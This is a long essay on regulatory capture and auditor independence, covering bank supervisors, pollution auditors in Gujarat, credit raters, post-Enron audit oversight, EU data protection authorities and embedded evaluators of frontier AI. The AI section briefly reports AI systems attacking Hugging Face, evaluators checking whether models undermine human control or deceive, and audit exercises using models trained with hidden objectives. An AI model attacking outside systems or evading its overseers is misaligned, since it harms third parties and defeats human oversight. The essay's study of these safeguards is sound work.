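Washington Mutual is a stronger case against the OTS. It was the largest thrift, with about $300 billion in assets, and paid 12% to 15% of the office's revenue. A Senate investigation found that OTS examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies there between 2004 and 2008, but that the office rarely used its powers to force changes. The OTS also resisted the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and wanted a harsher assessment of Washington Mutual's condition. SIEPR,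 an economic policy institute at Stanford University, cites the case as an example of poor coordination that let problems grow.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) closed Washington Mutual in September 2008. It was the largest bank failure in US history. JPMorgan Chase took over the bank's assets. Without that deal, the failure would have used up the entire fund that protects US depositors.

At IndyMac, another large thrift that failed that year, an OTS regional director let the bank count $18 million it received in May 2008 as if it had arrived by the end of March. The change made IndyMac look well capitalized. The Treasury's inspector general exposed this after the failure.

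The OTS comes closer than the FAA to meeting Carpenter's test. Its examiners knew about the problems at Washington Mutual, and it had the power to act, but its fees gave it a financial reason not to. It is still hard to prove that the fees explain the leniency. The law required thrifts to concentrate on housing loans, which exposed them badly when house prices fell, and other regulators with different funding also missed or tolerated reckless lending.

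Congress abolished the OTS in 2010, and other regulators took over its work in 2011. Most federal thrifts went to the Comptroller's office, which is also funded by fees from the banks it supervises. Banks can still choose between federal and state licences, though Congress made it harder for a bank facing a serious enforcement order to switch. The reform removed a weak regulator that lenders could choose, but kept much of the incentive that critics had blamed.

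### Testing the explanations

It is hard to detect capture by comparing banks under lenient regulators with banks under strict ones, because risky banks may seek out lenient regulators. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoided this problem by comparing examiners of the same bank. Since the 1990s, US rules have made federal and state regulators take turns examining many state-licensed banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. A bank cannot time the switch to suit its finances, so any consistent difference between federal and state ratings should come from the examiners. On average, the banks that rotated made up about 80% of US commercial banks and held 38% of all commercial bank assets.

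Examiners rate a bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, then give it an overall score. Federal examiners lowered this score almost twice as often as state examiners did at the same banks. State examiners partly offset these downgrades by raising scores more often. Federal and state ratings differed most on management, where examiners have the most room for judgment. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits.

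States whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures, and more of their banks could not repay the money they received in the 2008 bailout. A wider gap between a bank's state and federal ratings also predicted later distress at that bank. This suggests that lenient examiners were often delaying necessary action. Stricter examiners are not always better, however, since an unnecessary downgrade can stop a sound bank from lending.

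The reasons for the leniency give less support to theories of capture. In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues reported that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states, but in a 2013 version they found no support for corruption, including the revolving door. State examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where their agencies had less money and fewer skilled staff. An official who spares a bank to protect local jobs may be making a mistake, but is not necessarily serving the bank. One of the researchers worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of a system whose examiners compared well in the study, but the study used the regulators' own ratings and had a strong design.

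*Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, a study of US bank regulators by Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela, found that banks paying higher fees received more lenient supervision, borrowed more and took greater risks. Critics of the OTS said something similar. The finding does not mean that every industry levy causes leniency, because bank regulators, unlike most regulators, can lose a payer to a rival.

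The revolving door can encourage toughness as well as leniency, because officials may try to impress future employers by winning difficult cases. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues tested both possibilities in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. The researchers judged how tough the SEC was in each case by the money it recovered relative to investors' losses, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether it charged the chief executive.

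Overall, lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had enforced the law more aggressively. This makes sense because private firms will pay more for lawyers who have shown skill in court. The study also found signs of leniency in some groups of lawyers. It covers only cases that the SEC decided to bring, so the data would not show whether a lawyer had dropped an investigation as a favor to a future employer.

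The prospect of a future job may also affect courtroom lawyers differently from supervisors. Trials are public, and a lawyer's reputation depends partly on winning them. Bank examiners and AI inspectors work mostly in private, so outsiders would find it much harder to recognize good work or a favor to a possible employer.

### How AI companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February of that year. The experts came from government, universities, research organizations and think tanks, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

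In 15 interviews, experts said companies were influencing policy through agenda-setting, or affecting which issues officials pay attention to. Ordinary advocacy, such as lobbying, came up in 13. Ten experts mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of the information that reaches officials. Seven mentioned influence over the media, and seven thought officials deferred to people from AI companies because of their status. The revolving door was not among the six most common answers.

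These figures count interviews and do not measure how much each kind of influence matters. The interviewer also showed people a table of possible methods before asking which were relevant, and the table may have prompted some answers. The interviews predate most current AI laws, so they describe influence over the content of rules more than over their enforcement.

Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured US AI policy. They disagreed about what the policy should achieve, naming 14 goals, so they would probably also have disagreed about when it had departed from the public interest. Their main worry was that companies would get weak rules or none at all. Dickinson fears instead that large companies will shape new AI laws into barriers against smaller rivals. One law could do both if it imposed a lot of paperwork on everyone but few real limits on the largest developers.

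Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding AI research independently of companies, and strengthening rules on transparency and ethics. Longer terms for regulators would do little about agenda-setting, because an official who can't be dismissed may still depend on companies to learn which risks exist.

### Permanent supervisors for AI developers

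One way to reduce this dependence is to assign officials to watch each leading developer continuously. Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as giving officials both the power to gather information and wide discretion over how to use it. He argues that no other kind of regulation can manage the risks of frontier AI while preserving its benefits. He accepts that supervision is risky, and would use it only where other approaches cannot work and the goal is important enough to justify the risk.

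Banks and nuclear plants already have supervisors of this kind. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest US bank groups. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. An AI supervisor might read a developer's internal test results, question its engineers, attend meetings and examine a model before the developer uses it for its own research. Wills suggests that supervisors should be able to prohibit, delay, modify or reverse a model's release. Because only a handful of developers are at the frontier, a government could afford a team for each.

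Supervisors could also become too sympathetic to the company they see every day. The public would have trouble noticing, because supervisors exercise much of their judgment in private to protect developers' trade secrets. Wills proposes moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before working for a company they have supervised. He also suggests having them examine the same issue at several companies at once and dividing responsibility among agencies.

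Rotation has a drawback when experts are scarce, because a supervisor who has spent four years learning how one developer trains and tests its models takes some of that knowledge away when moving to another. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts a similar loss by limiting how long an inspector can stay at one plant. Staggering the moves would keep a team from losing all its experienced members at once. Agarwal and colleagues studied banks that moved between agencies, so they did not test the effect of rotating individual examiners between banks.

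A long cooling-off period could be more harmful. AI engineers can earn far more at a developer than in government, and many might refuse a public job that kept them out of the industry for years afterwards. The SEC study also suggests that ambitious officials can be tough enforcers. A narrower rule could ban supervisors from joining the developer they had overseen but let them work for others. US law has a similar rule for senior bank examiners, who must generally wait a year before joining a bank they examined.

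Dividing supervision among agencies makes it harder for a company to win over all of them, but the agencies can undermine each other. State examiners reversed some of the federal downgrades, and the OTS obstructed the FDIC at Washington Mutual. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision was tougher before US regulators began taking turns, when federal and state examiners both reviewed these banks in every cycle. Two AI supervisors would therefore work better if both could see the same evidence and either could order a temporary halt. That would make unnecessary halts more likely, so the developer would need a quick way to appeal.

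The developer must also not be able to choose between them. A law that let AI companies pick their supervisor, or replace it with a private evaluator they picked, would recreate the problem the OTS had with Countrywide.

Moving supervisors between companies would not have helped the FAA engineers whose managers overruled them on the rudder cables. Those engineers had kept their independence and reached a conclusion that Boeing disliked. An AI regulator could let managers overrule a safety objection but require them to send the objection and a written defense of their decision to an inspector general outside the chain of command, preferably before the company releases the model.

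## Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they check

Governments leave much of the checking of companies to private auditors hired by the companies. These auditors can lose a client by reporting bad news. A company that dislikes its auditor can usually just hire another, whereas Countrywide had to change its banking licence to get a more lenient supervisor.

### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there that could pollute heavily have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

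The old system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could ban those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

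The study covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting it choose one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, regardless of what the auditor reported. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

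The researchers also sent engineers to some plants under the old rules to check the auditors' reports. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Under the new rules, false reports fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the scheme.

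Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants in the sample. Honest audits might have changed much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

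The experiment introduced the new rules together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own, but they think the rules depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Without an adequate fee, even an honest auditor could not afford the laboratory tests.

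The result may also not carry over to every industry. A second engineer can measure the same chimney's emissions ten days later and get a comparable number, but two competent people can disagree about whether an AI model is safe.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Until the early 1970s they mostly sold their ratings to investors, but then they began to charge the companies and governments that issue the bonds. Regulators had written ratings into their rules, such as those on which bonds a bank could hold, so issuers needed a high rating more than an accurate one.

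The conflict of interest was fairly mild while credit rating agencies rated thousands of ordinary companies, each of which provided little of their income. In the 2000s, however, a small number of investment banks gave them a lot of lucrative work rating securities made from mortgages. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recount in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating.

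Many people who were not paid by issuers also misjudged the housing market, so these failures do not prove that fees corrupted the ratings. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite are better evidence. One found that, within a single agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings judged mortgage-type securities more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued them. The other compared how an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency rated the same companies. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

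In 2010 the US Senate passed an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have had a board choose the agency to rate each new security of this kind. The final law only ordered a study of the idea, and the SEC never put it into practice. Standard & Poor's paid about $1.4 billion in 2015 to settle federal and state claims over its pre-crisis ratings, but issuers still choose and pay most agencies.

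AI evaluators are more like the agencies that rated mortgage securities than those that rate ordinary bonds, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. An evaluator that offends one could lose much of its work.

### US company audits after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a committee of outside directors, rather than the executives, now hires them. Auditors can no longer sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

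The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to check the auditors. The SEC appoints its five members for five-year terms and approves its budget. Its funding comes from a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, so the board does not depend on the audit firms it inspects. It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine a firm or ban it from auditing public companies. It publishes its inspection reports, but keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

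Inspections seem to make auditors more careful. Some foreign governments, including China's, kept the board's inspectors out for years, which let researchers compare auditors who could expect an inspection with those who could not. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors subject to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

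Inspectors still find serious problems. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors deliberately pick many risky audits, so the typical audit is probably better. The board has also had trouble with staff moving to the firms it inspects. One employee who left for KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, took confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. KPMG used such lists to improve its inspection results, and in 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million over this and over cheating in training exams.

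Congress never took away companies' power to choose their auditors. Three former SEC chairs testified in 2002 that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not require it. When the oversight board revived the idea in 2011, the House voted to forbid it, and the board dropped it.

The board is now vulnerable mainly to the SEC. The SEC has been able to dismiss its members at will since the Supreme Court removed their extra protection in 2010, and it has replaced the chair after each of the last three changes of president. Erica Williams, who became chair in 2022, oversaw record penalties, including $25 million against KPMG's Dutch firm in 2024. She left in July 2025 at the request of the new SEC chair. The House had voted that May to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the plan failed in the Senate on procedural grounds. The compulsory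 fee keeps the board out of Congress's annual budget, but the SEC still approves its spending, and it then cut the board's 2026 budget by about 9% and its chair's pay by about half. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and three other new members.

### South Korea's assigned auditors

After a huge accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding, South Korea's parliament passed a law in 2017 that changed how auditors are chosen. Most listed companies can pick their own auditor for six years, but must then accept the financial regulator's choice for three. The first audits by firms the regulator chose covered 2020. Samsung Electronics had to give up the firm that had audited it for about four decades.

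The regulator sorts companies and audit firms by size and matches them, whereas the assignments in Gujarat were random. The matching is meant to keep a small audit firm from being assigned to Samsung. The company and its assigned auditor still negotiate the fee.

Some of the evidence that assigning auditors improves audits comes from an older rule under which the regulator assigned auditors only to certain companies, many in financial trouble. In *Does Auditor Designation by the Regulatory Authority Improve Audit Quality?* (2009), Jeong-Bon Kim and Cheong Yi found that companies with assigned auditors made less use of accounting estimates that can make profits look higher. Companies that know the regulator is watching may behave better anyway, so the assigned auditors may not explain the whole difference.

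Between 2006 and 2010, South Korea made listed companies change auditors every six years but let them choose the new one. Soo Young Kwon, Youngdeok Lim and Roger Simnett (2014) found that this raised fees without significantly improving audit quality. In Gujarat, a three-year limit on auditing the same plant did not stop auditors from filing false reports. Both cases suggest that rotation does little if the next auditor also needs to please the client.

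The average audit fee for a listed South Korean company roughly doubled between 2017 and 2022. Assignment accounts for only part of the increase, because the new law also required longer audits and checks on internal controls. Business groups complain that assigned auditors often do not know the company's industry and can charge more because the client cannot switch auditors. A fixed fee like the one in Gujarat would address the second complaint. The regulator has kept the rule, but in 2024 it announced an exemption for companies with especially good oversight of their audits. The higher costs are better documented than the benefits, which are hard to separate from those of the other reforms.

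### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to see an AI model mainly in its final form, shortly before release. By then a company may have been using it internally for months. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI systems had attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

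In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. They also signed a White House accord that commits AI companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The companies choose these evaluators themselves.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard because it also has a business helping other companies adopt Anthropic's models. After Enron, Congress restricted how far financial auditors could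 combine auditing with consulting.

OpenAI named four evaluators in November. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the plan). METR will look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but also publish some findings.

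Depending on the task, these evaluators can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records. They can publish, but OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove something merely because it is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions.

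Conversations with staff have stricter rules. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a safety test. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the assessment.

No evaluator at either company can block a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

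### The dispute over access

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI has retreated from its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Managers at Boeing screened questions from their certification staff to the FAA in much the same way.

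Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise". He had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody had forced OpenAI to give them access, but agrees that the terms fall short of the September pledge.

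OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Anthropic defends private access more generally, arguing that some safety information would help attackers or competitors, so evaluators should see it and publish their reasoning rather than the information itself.

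Both companies have a point about confidentiality, and a pilot is a reasonable way to find out which rules work. But the lack of standards is no reason for the company to control which employees an evaluator can speak to in confidence. An evaluator who needs permission for each new source will struggle to investigate a problem that managers would prefer to hide.

An evaluator chosen by a company can still criticize it. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. Anthropic had shared confidential material for the review, and it later gave METR more access. METR has traditionally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted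 free access and computing credits. It therefore had less to lose than an auditor that depends on client fees, but it still needs the companies' permission to evaluate them.

Kalkar and colleagues point out that many evaluators know the staff of AI companies socially, have worked with them, and share their views about which risks matter. Even an honest evaluator may therefore overlook the same dangers as the company, and better contracts would not solve this problem. Kalkar and colleagues also object that embedded evaluators focus on catastrophic risks from models, while schools, employers and hospitals need to know how a particular product works in their own setting.

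### The January 2026 auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent profession of AI auditors who would check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true and compare its practices with the law, industry standards and its own policies. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its protection against theft, and how its managers make safety decisions. They would cover risks ranging from misuse and unintended behavior to stolen models and social harms such as addiction.

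The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much trust to place in an audit. Level 1 matches the best current practice and would be the minimum for frontier developers. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more confidential information and examine the company more broadly. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company was deceiving them about anything important.

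If an auditor finds no dangerous behavior in a low-level audit of a model, the company might still have supplied a different version from the one its engineers use, or left out a relevant test result, without the auditor knowing. If the audit's level were published, investors and regulators would at least know how far such deception was still possible. Companies also change their systems constantly, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to withdraw a conclusion automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold.

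They recommend protecting auditors from pressure through standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They would also let auditors choose their own tests. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and their boards would receive the full report even if the public saw only a summary.

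A nonprofit modeled on the American accounting oversight board would check the auditors and could take away their accreditation, while the government would have the final say over the nonprofit's standards. That board's experience supports regular inspections but shows that such a body is vulnerable to whoever appoints its members and approves its budget. Several contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so they know the practical obstacles well but have an interest in a larger market for evaluations.

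The proposal relies partly on insurers and government buyers to demand audits, but Illinois will require annual audits of the largest developers from 2028. That makes it more urgent to settle who pays, because a company that must buy an audit every year has a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors.

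### Pooled funding for AI evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues develop one such alternative for licensed independent verification organizations. Their plan separates three jobs. An oversight body would decide which evaluators qualify and would review their work. A fund administrator, housed in that body but governed separately, would collect the money, assign evaluators and pay them. The evaluators would only evaluate, and neither they nor the AI companies would help run the fund.

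The law would require companies to pay an evaluation fee into a fund in advance, based on how complex their systems are and how often those systems change. A publicly accountable body would approve the fees, and outside auditors would examine the fund's accounts each year. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating tests, investigating incidents and checking whether a company had fixed a problem. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this work.

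Suppose a developer wants to release a new model that could help with cyberattacks. The administrator would invite bids from evaluators licensed for that kind of work. Each would submit a plan describing its tests and the information it needed. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would first reject plans that were technically inadequate or insecure, then compare prices. If several evaluators qualified, the committee would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. The developer could object by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not ask for a different evaluator simply because it expected a better result.

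The fund would pay the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work, regardless of how many faults it found. If the developer withheld information, the evaluator could ask an arbitrator for a binding decision. It could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the developer could not pass by withholding records. The developer and the oversight body would receive the full findings, and the public would get a statement of what the evaluator had tested, the result and its limits.

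Like the Gujarat experiment, this plan would use a central fund and stop the company from choosing who evaluates it, but the committee would pick evaluators by expertise instead of at random. That makes sense when few people can do the work, but it also gives the committee more room for favoritism. Evaluators might start to propose tests they thought the committee would like.

The accuracy bonus would be harder to copy, because AI evaluations often have no correct answer to compare with. Kalkar and colleagues suggest secretly mixing simulated cases into evaluators' normal work, as some forensic laboratories do. For AI, that could mean training a model with a hidden flaw and seeing who finds it. When Anthropic researchers ran an exercise like this in 2025, three of four teams discovered the model's hidden objective. The fourth was the only team without access to the model's internals and training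 data. A fund could use such tests to decide which evaluators get more assignments, although those who are good at finding planted flaws might still miss natural ones.

Neither proposal would give evaluators the power to halt a model. Kalkar and colleagues treat findings as evidence that regulators, courts, insurers and buyers can act on. Gujarat's auditors could not close plants either, but the state regulator could, and it did so often enough to worry the owners.

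The fund would also need protection from the government that created it. Kalkar and colleagues cite the SEC's supervision of the accounting oversight board as a model for approving the fund's fees and budget, but the SEC has used its powers over that board to replace its leaders and cut its spending. Advance payments and a reserve would let evaluators finish work they had started, even if the next budget were much smaller. But a government that could replace the administrator at will could also change who received the next assignment. Fixed terms for the committee would help only if the government could not dismiss members for choosing an evaluator whose findings embarrassed a favored company.

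## European data protection authorities and the EU AI Office

European Union (EU) law requires data protection authorities, which enforce the rules on personal data, to act with "complete independence". The EU's AI Office, which oversees developers of general-purpose AI models, has no such guarantee because it is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The authorities and the AI Office oversee many of the same companies.

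### What complete independence requires

The phrase comes from a 1995 data protection law. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained its meaning in three cases that the Commission brought against member states.

Germany's regional governments could scrutinize the authorities that checked how companies handled personal data, and could replace their decisions. Germany argued that the law only required the authorities to be independent of the companies. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, because a government may have its own interest in a case. It might want to search a company's database for tax purposes, or protect a company that matters to the local economy. The risk of interference was enough, without proof that a minister had interfered, because officials might practise "prior compliance" and decide cases the way they thought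 the government wanted.

Germany also objected that in a democracy, officials with power over citizens and companies should answer to a minister. The Court replied that a parliament or government can still appoint an authority's leaders, legislators can define its powers and demand reports, and courts can review its decisions. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court took nearly the opposite view, that democratic accountability requires a power to dismiss officials. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2010), which oversees the EU's institutions, concluded from the German case that an authority must not be part of the government.

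In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union found three arrangements at Austria's data protection commission incompatible with complete independence. The member who managed the commission's daily work was a federal official, whose superior elsewhere in the government could affect his promotion. According to EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, a senior official of the chancellor's department had held this job since 1980. The commission's office staff also worked for that department, which the commission was supposed to oversee, and the chancellor could demand information about any aspect of the commission's work. Austria had thought it sufficient that nobody could give the commission's members instructions. The court did not insist on a separate budget, provided that a ministry's control of money and staff did not affect decisions.

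In 2008 András Jóri began a six-year term as Hungary's data protection supervisor. He carried out high-profile investigations of the government's data practices, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*. The government then proposed a law that abolished his office at the end of 2011, and a new authority with much the same tasks opened under a different head. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with Hungary that a country may reorganize its authority, but held that it must let the current head finish the term unless the existing grounds for removal apply.

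That ruling closes an obvious way around for-cause removal, but it came less than six months before Jóri's term would have ended, and his replacement kept the job. The European Court of Human Rights also ruled in favor of Romania's chief anti-corruption prosecutor too late to restore her to office.

A supervisor guaranteed a full term may still worry about their next job. Peers (2014), a legal scholar, notes that a government could refuse to employ a former supervisor it disliked, or discourage private employers from hiring them. The Court also did not rule out renewable terms, although Hungary had pointed out that they carry a similar risk.

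### How Ireland came to oversee the largest technology companies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, sets detailed rules for data protection authorities. Each authority must have its own staff and a separate public budget. Its leaders serve terms of at least four years, and a government can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer qualify for the post. An authority can order a company to stop using personal data and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

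When a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country where it has its main European base leads the case. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and X all have theirs in Ireland. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in a country of little more than five million people, therefore leads cases involving companies that serve almost everyone in the EU.

The Irish government appoints up to three data protection commissioners after an open competition. They serve terms of four or five years, renewable once. The national budget funds the commission, which received less than €2 million in 2014 and more than €25 million a decade later. The commission is formally well protected from ministers, but Ireland relies heavily on taxes from a few multinational companies, so its government has the kind of economic interest that worried the Court in the German case.

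### Delays and disputes with other authorities

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained in June 2013 that Facebook was sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could obtain it. The Irish commission issued its final decision nearly ten years later, in May 2023. It was only partly responsible for the delay, because the dispute went to the Court of Justice twice and Meta sued to stop a later inquiry. Another complaint, about Facebook's legal basis for personalized advertising, was filed on the day the GDPR took effect and took more than four and a half years to decide.

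Other countries' authorities can object to a draft decision. If the lead authority does not accept their objections, the European Data Protection Board, which consists mainly of the national authorities, settles the dispute with a binding vote. By the end of 2023 the Board had settled nine disputes this way, eight of them over Irish drafts. In at least five of those eight, the final fine was far above what the Irish commission had proposed.

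| Company and subject | Final decision | Irish proposal | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late reporting of a data breach | 2020 | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, information given to users | 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, personalized advertising | 2023 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Instagram, personalized advertising | 2023 | €18–23 million | €180 million |
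| Meta, data transfers to the United States | 2023 | No fine | €1.2 billion |

Here other regulators examined the same draft and wanted a tougher result, which provides a benchmark that claims of regulatory leniency usually lack. That meets part of Carpenter's test for capture, but it does not show that the companies' efforts caused the leniency. Some of the fines also rose because the board found additional violations.

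In the two advertising cases, the board and the Irish commission disagreed about the law as well as the size of the fines. The commission had accepted that Facebook and Instagram could rely on their contracts with users to justify personalized advertising, but the board rejected this. In October 2023, at the request of Norway's authority, the board told the Irish commission to ban the practice across Europe within two weeks.

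The board also told the commission to open a wider investigation of Meta's use of sensitive data. The commission sued, arguing that the board had no power to direct an independent authority's investigations, and lost in the EU's General Court in January 2025. It had invoked its independence to resist supervision by other regulators who wanted it to do more.

### Large fines and small collections

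The Irish commission's €1.2 billion fine against Meta is the largest under the GDPR. The commission also fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 over data transfers to China, and Instagram €405 million in 2022 over its handling of children's data. By early 2026 the commission's fines totaled just over €4 billion, more than half the value of all GDPR fines in Europe.

The commission had collected only about €20 million of that, or 0.5%. It cannot collect a fine until an Irish court confirms it, and companies have appealed against nearly all of the large ones. Until the courts rule, the companies keep the money and can earn a return on it, which makes a fine less of a deterrent even if they eventually pay in full. Fines go to the Irish state, so the commission gains nothing from imposing a larger one.

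The commission defends its pace by pointing to the size of its cases and its duty to give companies a fair hearing, since a rushed decision may not survive an appeal. It also says that only four of the 47 authorities involved in the case on transfers to the United States objected to its draft. Its more recent record helps its argument. Other authorities did not object to the TikTok fine or to a €310 million fine on LinkedIn in 2024. In August 2024 the commission went to Ireland's High Court to stop X from training its AI model, Grok, on Europeans' posts, and within days X agreed to stop.

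Years of defeats at the board may have made the Irish commission tougher, or the early cases may have settled the hardest legal questions. The board was much more effective at correcting individual decisions than at reducing delay, because it could not vote until the lead authority had produced a draft. A new EU regulation should help reduce delay. From April 2027, it will generally give lead authorities 15 months to propose a decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases.

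AI companies can end up under the same authority. Italy's regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023, less than two weeks after a data leak. OpenAI had no European base at the time, so any national authority could act. In February 2024, OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users, and the Irish commission now leads its data protection oversight.

### The former Meta lobbyist

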